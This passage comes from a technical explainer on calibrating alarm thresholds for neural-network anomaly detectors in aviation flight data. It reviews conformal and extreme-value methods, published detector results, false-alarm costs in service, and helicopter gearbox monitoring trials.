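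Lowering $u$ provides more excesses and so a more stable estimate, but it also includes ordinary scores that the theory doesn't cover. *FourStat* (2026) describes a related method that fits a curve to the highest score in each block of data, such as each week's flights. This method needs enough data to form many blocks.

There is little evidence that these methods work at very low false alarm rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the fitted tail can in principle give a threshold for rates below 1 in $n$, but tests it only at rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

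Even with a modest target, a detector in service can raise more false alarms than intended. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, set $\alpha$ at 1% for data from two European Space Agency missions. Their detector flagged 2.3% of normal data on the first mission, where it used an autoencoder, and 19.9% on the second, where it used a clustering method. They describe $\alpha$ as a target rather than a guaranteed false alarm rate.

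### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration does give a guarantee, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The airline trains the network on one set of normal flights and scores a separate set of $n$ calibration flights. For a new flight with score $S_{\text{new}}$, the software computes a p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be for a normal flight:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \geq S_{\text{new}}}{n+1}$$

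The detector flags a new flight if $p \leq \alpha$. For example, if 4 of 999 calibration flights score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, state the guarantee as

$$P(p \leq \alpha) \leq \alpha$$

for a normal flight, provided that the new flight and the calibration flights are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution, so the new flight is no more likely than any other to have the highest score. The guarantee holds for any network, even a useless one. It limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many anomalies the monitor misses.

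With $n$ calibration flights, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration flights. With fewer, the monitor could never raise an alarm at that level. Even the DASHlink collection that Matthews released, with about 99,000 flights, would be slightly too small, and it includes anomalies that the airline would have to remove.

With exactly 99,999 flights, the monitor flags a new flight only if it scores higher than all of them. This is the largest-error rule again, so the threshold still depends on a single flight. The guaranteed false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the airline might have collected, so the rate with its actual set may be higher. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the airline would need about 300,000 flights and would again set the threshold at the highest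 score. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe corrections that provide this kind of confidence for a particular calibration set, but these corrections make the monitor miss more anomalies.

### How flight data break the guarantee

An airline could reach 99,999 scores by cutting 1,000 overlapping windows from each of 100 flights, but neighbouring windows share most of their data. If none of those flights met strong gusts, none of the 100,000 windows shows how the network reconstructs data recorded in them. One solution is to calibrate with one score per flight, such as its highest window score. The false alarm rate then applies to whole flights.

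If the airline calibrates by window, the false alarm rate also applies to each window. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) used an $\alpha$ of 0.001 for industrial data sampled every 10 seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. A monitor that tests a window every second for two hours runs 7,200 tests, so even a rate of 1 in 100,000 per window would cause false alarms on up to 7% of flights.

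Calibration flights can also differ from later ones. A set recorded in summer contains little icing, and a new aircraft type may respond differently to the controls. If the airline tells crews to extend the flaps later to save fuel, the network may flag flights that follow the new procedure correctly. Cleaning the calibration set can also make the threshold too low. An airline that removes the most unusual 5% of its recordings, as Schwaiger's team did, probably discards some normal flights with high scores, and similar flights will still occur in service.

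Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give a limit that holds even without exchangeability:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq \alpha + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}\,d_i$$

The weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, is the importance given to calibration flight $i$. The distance $d_i$, also between 0 and 1, measures how much swapping flight $i$ with the new flight changes the distribution of the whole sequence of scores. If every weight is 1 and every distance is 0.01, the limit is about $\alpha + 0.01$. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the limit is then about 1 in 100. Even a small change in conditions can therefore raise the limit far above a strict target, although the actual rate may be lower.

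Giving more weight to calibration flights similar to the one being checked can reduce the problem. In winter, for instance, the airline could give summer flights less weight. But the smallest possible p-value then depends on the total weight, so if the weights average 0.25, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 400,000 calibration flights. Weighting also can't make up for conditions missing from the calibration flights, such as a new aircraft type.

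In tests on single-channel data from web services, stock prices and other sources, Martinez Gil and colleagues adjusted the weights as new data arrived. With one forecasting model, the calibration error, which measures the gap between the requested and actual false alarm rates, fell to 0.025, compared with 0.038 for ordinary conformal calibration and 0.075 for a normal distribution. The improvement is useful when the target false alarm rate is a few per cent, but an error of 0.025 is 2,500 times a target of 1 in 100,000.

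### Thresholds that use labels

If labelled anomalies are available, researchers can try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1 score. This is legitimate if they choose the threshold on one labelled set and test it on another. If they choose it on the test set, the score shows only what the detector could achieve if the test labels were already known. Martinez Gil and colleagues call this an "oracle" strategy and used it for their F1 scores, as the FCVAE team did for web data.

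Even a properly chosen threshold depends on how common anomalies are in the labelled data. Suppose the log scores average 0 for normal flights and 2 for anomalous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If a third of the flights are anomalous, as in the DASHlink data, a threshold of 1.12 gives the highest F1 score, 0.78, and flags 13% of normal flights. If only 4% of an airline's flights are anomalous, the same threshold gives an F1 score of 0.33. The best threshold is then about 2.0, which gives an F1 score of 0.49 and flags 2.3% of normal flights.

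Labels can also influence a threshold indirectly. Templin and colleagues set the threshold at the mean plus $z$ standard deviations and calculated $z$ from the known percentage of anomalies in the training set. If 4% of flights are anomalous, $z$ is 1.75, because 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The method doesn't need a label for each flight, but someone must already have counted the anomalies in the training set.

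Knowing how many flights are anomalous helps in setting the threshold. If a monitor flags exactly that many flights, its precision and recall are equal, so the F1 score isn't reduced by one being much lower than the other. An airline looking for unknown hazards would have to guess the number. Suppose 40 of its 1,000 flights are anomalous. If it guesses 1% and flags 10 flights, it finds at most a quarter of the anomalies. If it guesses 10% and flags 100, at least 60 of the alarms are false.

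The team also relied on labels to choose the logarithm, since measuring which transform detects anomalies best requires knowing which flights are anomalous. Researchers likewise rely on labels when they pick a percentile, $k$ or $\beta$ by comparing detection results. In a fair test of an unsupervised monitor, they would choose the transform and these values before anyone looked at the labels.

Experts can also adjust the threshold by judgement. Wang, Lucic and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems*, inspected flight tracks with scores near the threshold and changed either the threshold or the network if the split between normal and abnormal tracks looked wrong. This is a sensible way to set up a tool, but the tracks used to adjust it can't also provide an independent test of it.

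### Separate thresholds for airports, aircraft and flight phases

A single threshold can give the intended false alarm rate across all flights but the wrong rate in almost every group of flights. Suppose 90% of an airline's flights land at a calm airport and 10% at a windy one, where scores are typically 1.8 times as high. Suppose also that log scores average 0 at the calm airport and 0.6 at the windy one, with a standard deviation of 0.3 at both. A threshold that flags 1% of all normal flights then flags 0.05% of those at the calm airport and 9.6% of those at the windy one. About 96% of the false alarms come from the windy airport, while an anomaly at the calm airport has to be unusually large to be flagged.

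Thresholds vary with the setting. Maguire and colleagues used values from 29 to 38 for different simulated driving scenarios. In their flight-track study, Wang, Lucic and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven airports. Aircraft type also matters. They left helicopters out of the training data, and helicopters made up 42% of the tracks flagged at Las Vegas in January 2018.

However, each group needs its own calibration flights. With ten airports and three aircraft types, guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for each combination would take about 3 million flights. An airline could instead divide each score by the median for its group and calibrate all the groups together. This works if the groups differ only in their typical score. If one group's scores also have a heavier tail, that group will still produce too many false alarms.

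False alarms add up when each flight phase or channel has its own threshold. If climb, cruise and descent each have a 1% false alarm rate, up to 3% of normal flights trigger at least one alarm, because every flight goes through all three. With 20 independent channels at 0.1% each, about 2% do. To control the total rate, the airline can put the scores for each phase or channel on a common scale, keep only the highest score from each flight, and calibrate a single threshold for it.

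### Requiring several flags in a row

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several successive windows exceed the threshold. If each normal window has a 1% chance of exceeding it and the windows are independent, the chance that three particular windows in a row do so is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. But successive windows are rarely independent. If a window that exceeds the threshold has an 80% chance of being followed by another that does, the chance is $0.01 \times 0.8^2 = 0.64\%$, which is 6,400 times as high.

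An airline therefore can't rely on multiplying the rates, but it can calibrate the complete rule. It takes the lowest score in each run of three windows, then the highest of these values across the flight. The rule raises an alarm exactly when this number exceeds the threshold, so the number can serve as the flight's score in conformal calibration.

Stocco and Calzana compared the average error over several recent frames with the threshold, so that one odd frame would not set off an alarm. Maguire and colleagues' software fitted a curve to the last 15 errors, extended it seven steps into the future, and raised an alarm if the last three predicted errors exceeded the threshold. This can give an earlier warning when the error rises steadily, but predictions further ahead are less certain.

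A persistence rule that requires high error in three separate 10-second windows misses short faults, such as flaps that extend 15 seconds late. It can also delay an alarm by up to 30 seconds, which may be too long for a cockpit monitor on final approach. The delay doesn't matter for analysis after landing, and the airline can catch short faults there by running one rule for brief, large errors and another for longer, smaller ones.

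### Recalibrating as operations change

Streaming versions of peaks-over-threshold update the threshold as scores arrive. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains that one of them, DSPOT, first subtracts a moving average of recent normal scores. This lets it adjust to gradual changes in the typical score. For an airline, the difficulty is adjusting to harmless changes without also adjusting to a developing hazard.

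Alcarria and colleagues retrained their detectors every month on the previous month's data, but let the threshold change only slowly. Each new threshold was 5% of the newly calculated value plus 95% of the old threshold, and it could not move by more than 5% at a time. If a new procedure doubled the threshold that an airline needed, the actual threshold would have risen by only 46% after a year. Crews following the new procedure would keep triggering alarms for a long time, but a brief run of bad data would have little effect on the threshold.

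Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects a change in the scores and then quickly adapts to the new, anomalous pattern, which reduces the number of alarms. That may suit an operator who already knows about the problem, but in flight data, fast adaptation could let readings from a slowly failing sensor or a gradual drift towards faster approaches become part of the reference data before anyone investigated.

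It is safer to test for drift separately and let analysts decide whether to recalibrate. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a test that uses a conformal martingale, a running score of the evidence that new flights no longer resemble the calibration flights. One version starts at 1 and multiplies the score by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ after each flight, where $p$ is the flight's p-value. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the score unchanged, a p-value of 1 halves it, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three flights in a row at 0.01 would raise the score from 1 to 125.

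If nothing has changed, the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Strictly, this holds only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, which a single fixed calibration set doesn't ensure. If the total does reach 100, analysts still have to find out whether the scores rose because of the season, a new procedure, a faulty sensor or a change in how crews fly. They should recalibrate only if the new pattern is safe, and keep the old calibration set to measure how far operations have moved.

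## How well do these detectors find known problems in real flight data?

In tests on real airline data, F1 scores for autoencoders range from 0.09 to 0.98. Much of this range comes from how researchers set up the tests. Some tuned their detectors on labelled anomalies, and some tested on data with unusually many anomalies. NASA's take-off results are probably the most informative. A well-tuned VAE there found about three quarters of the labelled anomalies, and a little over half of its alarms were correct. The same design did much worse with other settings or on new data.

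### Take-offs that lost airspeed

Memarzadeh and colleagues introduced the CVAE in a 2020 study that used 60 seconds of data from each of 30,000 nominal and 1,000 anomalous take-offs. A take-off counted as anomalous if its airspeed dropped by more than 20 knots, a simple stand-in for operational significance that experts supplied. An exceedance rule with the same limit would find all 1,000 anomalous take-offs and raise no false alarms, so the test can't show that the network is better than a rule.

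Templin and colleagues report that the CVAE had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.53 when the training data included the anomalies. At these rates, it would find 530 of the 1,000 anomalous take-offs in the full collection and raise about 1,180 false alarms. Flagging take-offs at random would give a precision of 0.03, so the CVAE did much better than chance, but more than two thirds of its alarms were false.

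The CVAE still did better than two older methods that need no labels: k-means++, which groups similar flights, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data. On average, the CVAE's precision was about 24% higher than theirs and its recall about 26% higher.

Memarzadeh and colleagues reported that training on nominal flights alone raised precision by 36.8 percentage points and recall by 27.3, which would bring precision to about 0.68 and recall to about 0.80. On the full collection, false alarms would fall from about 1,180 to about 380. ADOPT, a recurrent network that learns from labelled flights, was still about 10% better on both measures.

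This fits the team's experiment with $\beta$, in which 0.5 worked much better than 0.001. Raising $\beta$ and removing the anomalies both stop the network from learning to rebuild them. In this test, the team used the 20-knot label to identify the anomalies to remove, so the network benefited indirectly from the rule it was meant to work without.

In 2023, Templin and colleagues tested an upgraded version on 27,346 take-offs, of which 657 (2.4%) had the same kind of airspeed drop. They used five continuous channels, including airspeed and pitch, and two that record whether the autothrottle and one autopilot mode were on. They tried an ordinary VAE with Gaussian latent variables and two designs with binary latent variables, because a quantum computer could eventually supply binary values.

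The Gaussian VAE had a precision of 0.579, a recall of 0.778 and an F1 score of 0.663. The better of the two on–off designs had an F1 score of 0.666, which is no real improvement, and the simpler one had 0.495. On a test set of about 5,470 take-offs, a fifth of the collection, the Gaussian VAE would catch about 102 of 131 anomalies and raise about 74 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 1.4%.

These scores are averages over 16 training runs. The Gaussian VAE's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs, so two runs of the same network on the same data could easily differ by 0.1. If a study trains each network only once, a gain of a few hundredths may therefore be due to chance.

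### Untuned settings and new data

Templin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on labelled flights overestimates the performance to expect when no labels are available, as is often the case in aviation. To estimate the effect, they trained networks with all 20 combinations of four latent space sizes and five values of $\beta$.

Average F1 scores across the three designs ranged from 0.31 to 0.54 with $\beta$ at 50 or 100, and from 0.20 to 0.33 with $\beta$ at 1 (the standard VAE), 10 or 25. Even 0.20 is better than the 0.05 that a monitor would score by flagging every take-off, but an airline without labels would not know whether its network was nearer 0.20 or 0.66.

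Performance may not change smoothly with $\beta$, since values of 1 and 25 both did better than 10. The drop from the tuned results is also surprisingly steep, because networks with a $\beta$ of 50, close to the tuned value of 60, scored no more than 0.54.

The team suggests tuning the detector on a small labelled set that includes relevant anomalies. This should help with hazards the airline can already describe, but the resulting settings may not suit unknown hazards.

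The team then tested its trained networks on an independent collection of take-offs from DASHlink, with the same channels and 20-knot label. The Gaussian VAE's F1 score fell from 0.663 to 0.356. Training it further on the new flights raised the score only to 0.420. The team had recalculated the threshold on the new data, so an outdated threshold doesn't explain the fall.

Templin and colleagues take the small gain from further training as a sign that the settings matter a great deal. Another possible reason is that the new collection was small. Only half of its 2,681 take-offs were available for further training, compared with almost 22,000 for the original networks. The other half contained about 28 anomalies, so finding or missing one changed recall by 3.6 percentage points. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but all three designs performed considerably worse, and the best of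 them lost about 0.3.

### Landings that experts judged

A label based on one limit is of little use for assessing anomalies that need judgement. In *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Deep Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, Jasra, Valentino and colleagues (2025) therefore compared their detectors' results with the verdicts of experts who had not seen those results. They used the last three minutes of each of 2,500 DASHlink flights by three aircraft. Each approach contains about 380,000 numbers, from 132 channels converted to 16 samples per second.

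The team built ordinary autoencoders, not VAEs, from five kinds of network: a convolutional network, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a Transformer, and an LSTM with self-attention. Self-attention lets a network give more weight to the most important moments in a recording, wherever they occur, and a Transformer relies on it throughout.

Before training, a program that looks for isolated data points sorted the flights, and the team kept 2,189 that it classed as normal. The alarm threshold was the largest reconstruction error on these normal flights. The final test used 115 flights, of which the experts judged 25 anomalous:

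| Method | Anomalies found (of 25) | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules | 22 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| LSTM or GRU | 20 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional network | 22 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Transformer | 23 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 24 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The best network found two more anomalies than the rules, but with so few anomalies, the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 80% to almost 100% for the network and 69% to 97% for the rules. However, the rules missed three anomalies and the network missed only one, so the network must have found at least two confirmed anomalies that the rules missed. That is a promising start, because finding such flights is the main reason to use a network.

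The false-alarm figures are less clear. Jasra and colleagues write that all the alarms from the LSTM and GRU matched the experts' verdicts, but a precision of 0.83 implies four false alarms. They also describe 34 normal flights as false positives of the conventional rules. If that is right, the rules' precision was 39%, not 100%.

Even with zero false alarms on 90 normal flights, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence. The team set the threshold at the score of the worst-reconstructed normal flight, so an anomaly had to score higher than every normal flight to trigger an alarm. Because 24 of the 25 anomalies did, most of the anomalies in this test were probably pronounced. In the NASA take-off data, by contrast, the scores of normal and anomalous flights overlapped.

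### AnoSense and its 97%

Dudukcu, Taskiran and Kahraman (2025), in *AnoSense*, report an accuracy of 97.07% on NASA's landing data, one of the highest figures on that data. Their abstract labels this figure as precision, but the results section shows that it is accuracy. Of the 99,837 landings, 10.2% were anomalous, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 89.8%.

Precision and recall are more informative. AnoSense had a precision of 89.3%, a recall of 85.0% and an F1 score of 0.87 on validation data, before the team shrank the network to fit on a Raspberry Pi. Four other networks had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.85. Shrinking the network from 1,453 to 497 kilobytes lowered its test accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, so computation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to running such a detector on small hardware.

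Unlike the other detectors, AnoSense learns from examples labelled "nominal" or "anomaly" and doesn't use reconstruction error as its score. Its designers describe it as based on an autoencoder, and its layers narrow and widen like an autoencoder's, but they feed a final layer that outputs one of the two labels. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of helicopter engines, notes that training a fault detector this way is straightforward when there are enough labelled data. The study's own autoencoder needs no labelled faults, because its threshold is based on the errors on healthy engines.

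The labels seem to help considerably. The plain CVAE of Akbari Asanjan and colleagues, which had no anomalies to learn from, found only 5% of the speed anomalies in a subset of the same landing data. Speed anomalies make up 69% of all anomalies in the full collection. If the CVAE's recall for each type stayed the same there, it would find about 12% of all anomalies, compared with 85% for AnoSense. AnoSense also had 20 channels instead of ten, so labels may not explain the whole difference.

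An airline can use a detector like AnoSense to find problems that the airline can already define and label. The test doesn't show whether AnoSense would detect anything else, because all three types of anomaly were in its training data. A more revealing test would leave late flaps out of the training data and check whether the network still flagged them. The team also took its training and test flights from a single collection, which covered one type of regional jet over three years. The test therefore doesn't show whether AnoSense would perform worse on new data, as NASA's networks did.

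### Why the figures differ so much

The share of anomalies in the test data has a large effect on precision. The last column of the table shows what each detector's precision would be if 2.4% of flights were anomalous, as in the 2023 take-off study, and its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same:

| Study and detector | Use of labels | Share anomalous | Precision | Recall | Precision at 2.4% |
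|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memarzadeh and colleagues, CVAE, take-offs | Tuning | 3.2% | 31% | 53% | 25% |
| The same, nominal training data | Tuning and cleaning | 3.2% | 68% | 80% | 61% |
| Templin and colleagues, Gaussian VAE, take-offs | Tuning | 2.4% | 58% | 78% | 58% |
| Templin and colleagues, on–off VAE, late flaps | Tuning | 4.5% | 59% | 65% | 43% |
| Dudukcu and colleagues, AnoSense, landings | Training | 10.2% | 89% | 85% | 64% |
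| Jasra and colleagues, LSTM with self-attention, landings | None by hand; a program cleaned the data | 21.7% | 100% | 96% | At least 42% |

The range of precision becomes much narrower. AnoSense's precision falls from 89% to 64%, close to the Gaussian VAE's 58%. The LSTM's lower limit of 42% assumes a false alarm rate of 3.3%, the highest rate consistent with its test on 90 normal flights.

The late-flap result shows how researchers can raise precision by leaving out nominal flights. Templin and colleagues used all 954 late-flap landings from the full collection but only about 20,300 of its 89,663 nominal ones. Their network's false alarm rate was about 2.1%. At that rate, the same network would raise about 1,880 false alarms on all the nominal landings, instead of about 430. Precision would fall from 59% to 25% and the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.36. Using fewer nominal flights is reasonable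 for comparing detectors, but it overstates how well the detector would do on the full collection.

The type of anomaly can affect a detector's F1 score more than the network's design does. Akbari Asanjan's CVAE scored 0.61 for late flaps but only 0.09 for speed anomalies, while Templin's network, which has a different design, scored 0.62 for late flaps. An average over several types of anomaly therefore depends heavily on how many of each the dataset contains.

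Artificial anomalies are a further difficulty because researchers decide how obvious to make them. In a 2016 test that Dudukcu and colleagues use for comparison, Nanduri and Sherry detected 9 of 11 anomalies in simulated flights, with no false alarms. Jasra and colleagues explain that Nanduri and Sherry had inserted the anomalies themselves. The DAE detector found 93% of the windows in invented crashes but only 30% of the anomalous windows in a real diversion.

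That 30% also depends on counting windows rather than flights. DAE missed most of the anomalous windows but flagged the flight, so its recall for this case was 100% by flight. One alarm may be enough for an analyst to start a review after landing, but in live monitoring each missed window can delay the alarm. The NASA take-off and landing tests avoid this ambiguity because they use one window per flight.

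Counting by window can also make false alarms look more numerous. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of autonomous drones, an autoencoder flagged 39 windows in supposedly nominal data, all from four flights.

### When a false alarm is a real anomaly

Those 39 windows would normally count as false alarms because they were in the nominal data. When the researchers examined them by hand, they found that all four flights showed the uncertain behaviour the detector was meant to find. The filter that prepared the training data had missed these flights. After the review, false alarms fell from 39 to zero.

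The very high threshold makes this result less impressive. Most windows had a reconstruction error below 0.05, but the team set the threshold at 0.3 because it expected a few anomalies to remain in the data. The flagged windows were therefore extreme cases, and a lower threshold might have flagged ordinary manoeuvres too. The team had already found that turns at waypoints and changes of flight mode caused sudden peaks in the error, and it averaged four successive windows to smooth them out.

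NASA's take-off data have the same problem, because the labels cover only airspeed drops. If a detector flags a take-off with an abnormal pitch movement but no large loss of airspeed, the flag counts as a false alarm, even though the designers wanted the detector to find such take-offs.

Missing labels can hide missed anomalies as well as correct alarms, so the detectors are not necessarily better than their scores. Suppose that 20 of the roughly 74 false alarms in the take-off test were real anomalies of other kinds. Precision would rise from 58% to 69%. But if the test set contained 100 such anomalies in all, the detector would have missed the other 80, and recall would fall from 78% to 53%.

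Only a review of the flights can show how many of the apparent false alarms are real anomalies. Ideally, the reviewers should not know which flights the detector flagged, because someone who expects a problem may find one in an ordinary flight. They should also review some unflagged flights, because reviewing only flagged ones would let them correct the measured precision but tell them nothing about the anomalies the detector missed.

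### Candidates from live radar tracks

NASA's 2023 demonstration used live radar tracks that had no labels. Memarzadeh and colleagues presented two of the landings that their CVAE flagged: the business jet's short turn onto final approach at Philadelphia and the Airbus's possible misalignment at Denver. They called both "candidates".

The demonstration shows that the whole process works on live data. A high score can also flag an event that a safety analyst would recognise and want to check, since the short turn is obvious in a plot of the track.

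Two examples can't show how often the alarms are right. Suppose the program scores 10,000 landings, of which 100 are unusual, and flags 200 landings at random. On average, two of the flagged landings will be unusual, so even random flagging could produce two such examples. The CVAE is almost certainly better than that, given its results on take-offs. In the same presentation, the team lists low precision as a weakness of the method, with "a high number of false positives and low reliability".

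We can infer even less about recall from the examples. Other aircraft may have made equally short turns at Philadelphia without triggering an alarm, and finding them would require a search that doesn't depend on the CVAE's score. A simple rule for the distance at which an aircraft lines up with the runway might also have flagged the jet, so the example doesn't show that a neural network was necessary.

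An unusual track also does not prove that anything was unsafe. A controller may have asked the jet to turn early to fit it ahead of other traffic, and the crew may have flown the turn well. The radar track does not include the controller's instructions or the cockpit settings. An analyst would need the radio recordings or the airline's flight data to decide whether the landing was a safety problem.

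## How many alarms would be false in service, and how can they be reduced?

In service, almost all the alarms from a detector like NASA's first CVAE would probably be false, because real anomalies are much rarer on ordinary flights than in test data. An airline can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, reviewing only the highest scores or training the detector on experts' verdicts. All three can cause real anomalies to be missed, and training on verdicts tends to favour the kinds that experts already know.

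### From a test result to an airline's flights

A detector's precision depends on its recall $r$, its false alarm rate $f$ and the share of flights that are anomalous, $\pi$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the take-off test, 1 flight in 31 was anomalous. The first CVAE had a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.31, which implies false alarms on about 3.9% of normal flights.

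Now suppose an airline runs the same detector on 100,000 flights, of which 1 in 1,000 is anomalous. This share is only an illustration, since the true one is unknown. The detector would find 53 of the 100 anomalous flights and flag about 3,930 normal ones. Only 1.3% of the alarms, or one in 75, would be true. The later detectors do better, but most of their alarms would still be false:

| Detector | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
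|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE, mixed training data | 3.9% | 53 | 3,930 | 1.3% |
| CVAE, nominal training data | 1.3% | 80 | 1,270 | 5.9% |
| Gaussian VAE of 2023 | 1.4% | 78 | 1,390 | 5.3% |
| AnoSense, trained on labels | 1.2% | 85 | 1,160 | 6.8% |

The table's results hold only if each detector performs as well in service as it did in its test, an optimistic assumption given how much worse NASA's networks performed on new data. The results also depend on the assumed share of anomalous flights. The first detector's precision would be 12% if 1 flight in 100 were anomalous, and 0.13% if 1 in 10,000 were.

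Improving the first detector's recall would barely help, because its precision would rise only to 2.5% even if it caught every anomaly. For half of its alarms to be true at its present recall, it would have to flag at most about 1 in 1,900 normal flights, compared with 1 in 25 now.

### Unusual flights and unsafe flights

Such a low false alarm rate is hard to reach because the reconstruction error measures how poorly a flight fits the patterns the network has learned, while an airline wants to know whether the flight had a safety problem. In *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues attribute the many false alarms from unsupervised detectors to this mismatch between statistically significant and operationally significant anomalies. Whether an event is operationally significant depends on the aircraft, the weather, the airport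 layout and how controllers are managing traffic, and experts can disagree about the same event.

The network may reconstruct a recording badly even when the crew flew well, for example if the approach was gusty, a rarely used runway had an unusual approach path, or a sensor stuck. When researchers applied autoencoders to flight trajectories, the highest anomaly scores corresponded to poor weather and lower ones to controllers' tactical instructions.

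A flight can be operationally significant but statistically ordinary. In NASA's labelled landing data, 22.9% of the windows have a speed anomaly. A network trained on the whole collection learns a deviation that common as part of the normal pattern, even if it is undesirable. Raising or lowering the threshold can't correct this, because it doesn't change how the flights rank by score.

### What a false alarm costs

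When flights are analysed after landing, false alarms mainly take up analysts' time. An expert may label only about a dozen flights an hour. At that rate, reviewing the first detector's roughly 3,980 alarms would take about 330 hours, or roughly six hours for each real anomaly found. Airlines typically employ only a few flight data analysts, so a real anomaly could wait weeks for review.

False alarms in the cockpit would make crews trust the monitor less. If the monitor performed like the first detector, a pilot making 400 landings a year would get about 16 false warnings a year and a true one roughly every five years. The pilot would then have good reason to doubt the next warning. Memarzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that users will trust a decision support tool and respond to it appropriately only if it has low rates of both false alarms and missed anomalies.

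An extra warning can also distract a crew that is already dealing with others. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Flight Data Using Convolutional Variational Auto-Encoder* (Memarzadeh, Matthews and Avrekh, 2020), the journal version of the take-off study, cites a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board on how multiple alerts affect pilots. The Board wrote it after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In each, a faulty sensor set off several alerts at once. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without all of those alerts. The evidence is indirect because these were conventional alerts, but a faulty sensor would probably raise a VAE's reconstruction error too, and an on-board monitor might then add its own warning to the others.

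In maintenance, a false alarm can lead to a needless inspection or the removal of a healthy part. *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation* (Meissner, 2025) reports that most aircraft inspections find no defect. Operators hope to save money by replacing some of these inspections with automatic monitoring, but each false alarm reduces that saving.

### Two trials on helicopter gearboxes

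Helicopter maintenance engineers have already used learned anomaly models in service. Many helicopters carry sensors that measure gearbox vibration. Software reduces each measurement to a set of indicators, and the conventional method raises an alert when an indicator crosses a threshold.

In 2002, this method missed a large crack in a gear of a Super Puma's main gearbox. Engineers removed the gearbox only because a detector found a metal chip that a secondary crack had happened to shed. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then commissioned GE Aviation and the operator Bristow Helicopters to try machine learning. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the results.

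GE Aviation used Gaussian mixture models, which describe normal data as a sum of bell curves, instead of autoencoders. Like autoencoders, these models learn from past recordings and give a poor score to data that don't fit. The main models each combined eight indicators into one score. The past recordings contained undetected faults, so the software removed the parts of each model that seemed to represent abnormal data. The share of data to remove would normally be set to 1% or 2%, but the team used 8% because sensor faults were so common. When the team ran the models on the old Super Puma recordings, the score for the cracked gear became clearly abnormal about 40 flying hours before the gearbox was removed.

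Bristow then tried the system on its Super Puma fleet for six months in 2006 and for almost all of 2008:

| Trial and method | Alerts | Flying hours | Alerts per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, conventional | 1,381 | 9,951 | 13.9 |
| 2006, learned models | 1,484 | 9,951 | 14.9 |
| 2008, conventional | 1,749 | 11,096 | 15.8 |
| 2008, learned models | 1,509 | 11,096 | 13.6 |
| 2008, learned models, stricter threshold | 587 | 11,096 | 5.3 |

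At the original thresholds, the learned models raised about as many alerts as the conventional method. The conventional method's count for 2008 includes some alerts that an optional filter would have hidden from the operator, so the learned models' small advantage that year may not be real.

Nobody knows how many of these alerts were false. Bristow asked for reports on the condition of the gearboxes it had removed but received none during the trials. For its case studies, the team counted a fault indication as correct if Bristow decided maintenance was necessary and the data then returned to normal. This test is weak because replacing a healthy gearbox that vibrated unusually would also return the data to normal.

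Of 15 case studies from the first trial, six were faults that only the learned models detected. Five of these were in the sensors, wiring or other monitoring equipment, and the sixth was a possible gearbox fault. An engineer would want to repair a broken sensor, but sensor faults are not the danger that led the CAA to start the project.

A short circuit in a sensor cable led engineers to work on a tail rotor unnecessarily. In April 2007, Bristow replaced an accessory gearbox after a brief spike in the data set off conventional alerts, though the gearbox might have lasted until a planned change in June. The learned models did not raise an alert for that spike.

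In the first trial, a small number of aircraft with persistent problems caused most of the alerts. The same could happen with flight data. If one faulty airspeed sensor affects 50 flights before anyone repairs it, the airline gets 50 alarms but has only one problem to investigate. Grouping alarms by aircraft and channel could therefore save a lot of work without changing the detector.

The CAA concluded that the system was effective and practical, and the project report recommended a plan to introduce such systems across the helicopter fleets that support the UK's offshore industry. The missing gearbox reports remained a concern. The CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring* (2018) added a process for giving operators detailed, timely reports on the condition of components, after a recommendation from UK accident investigators. An airline that used a VAE for maintenance would need the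 same feedback to learn which alarms were false.

### Stricter thresholds and ranked lists

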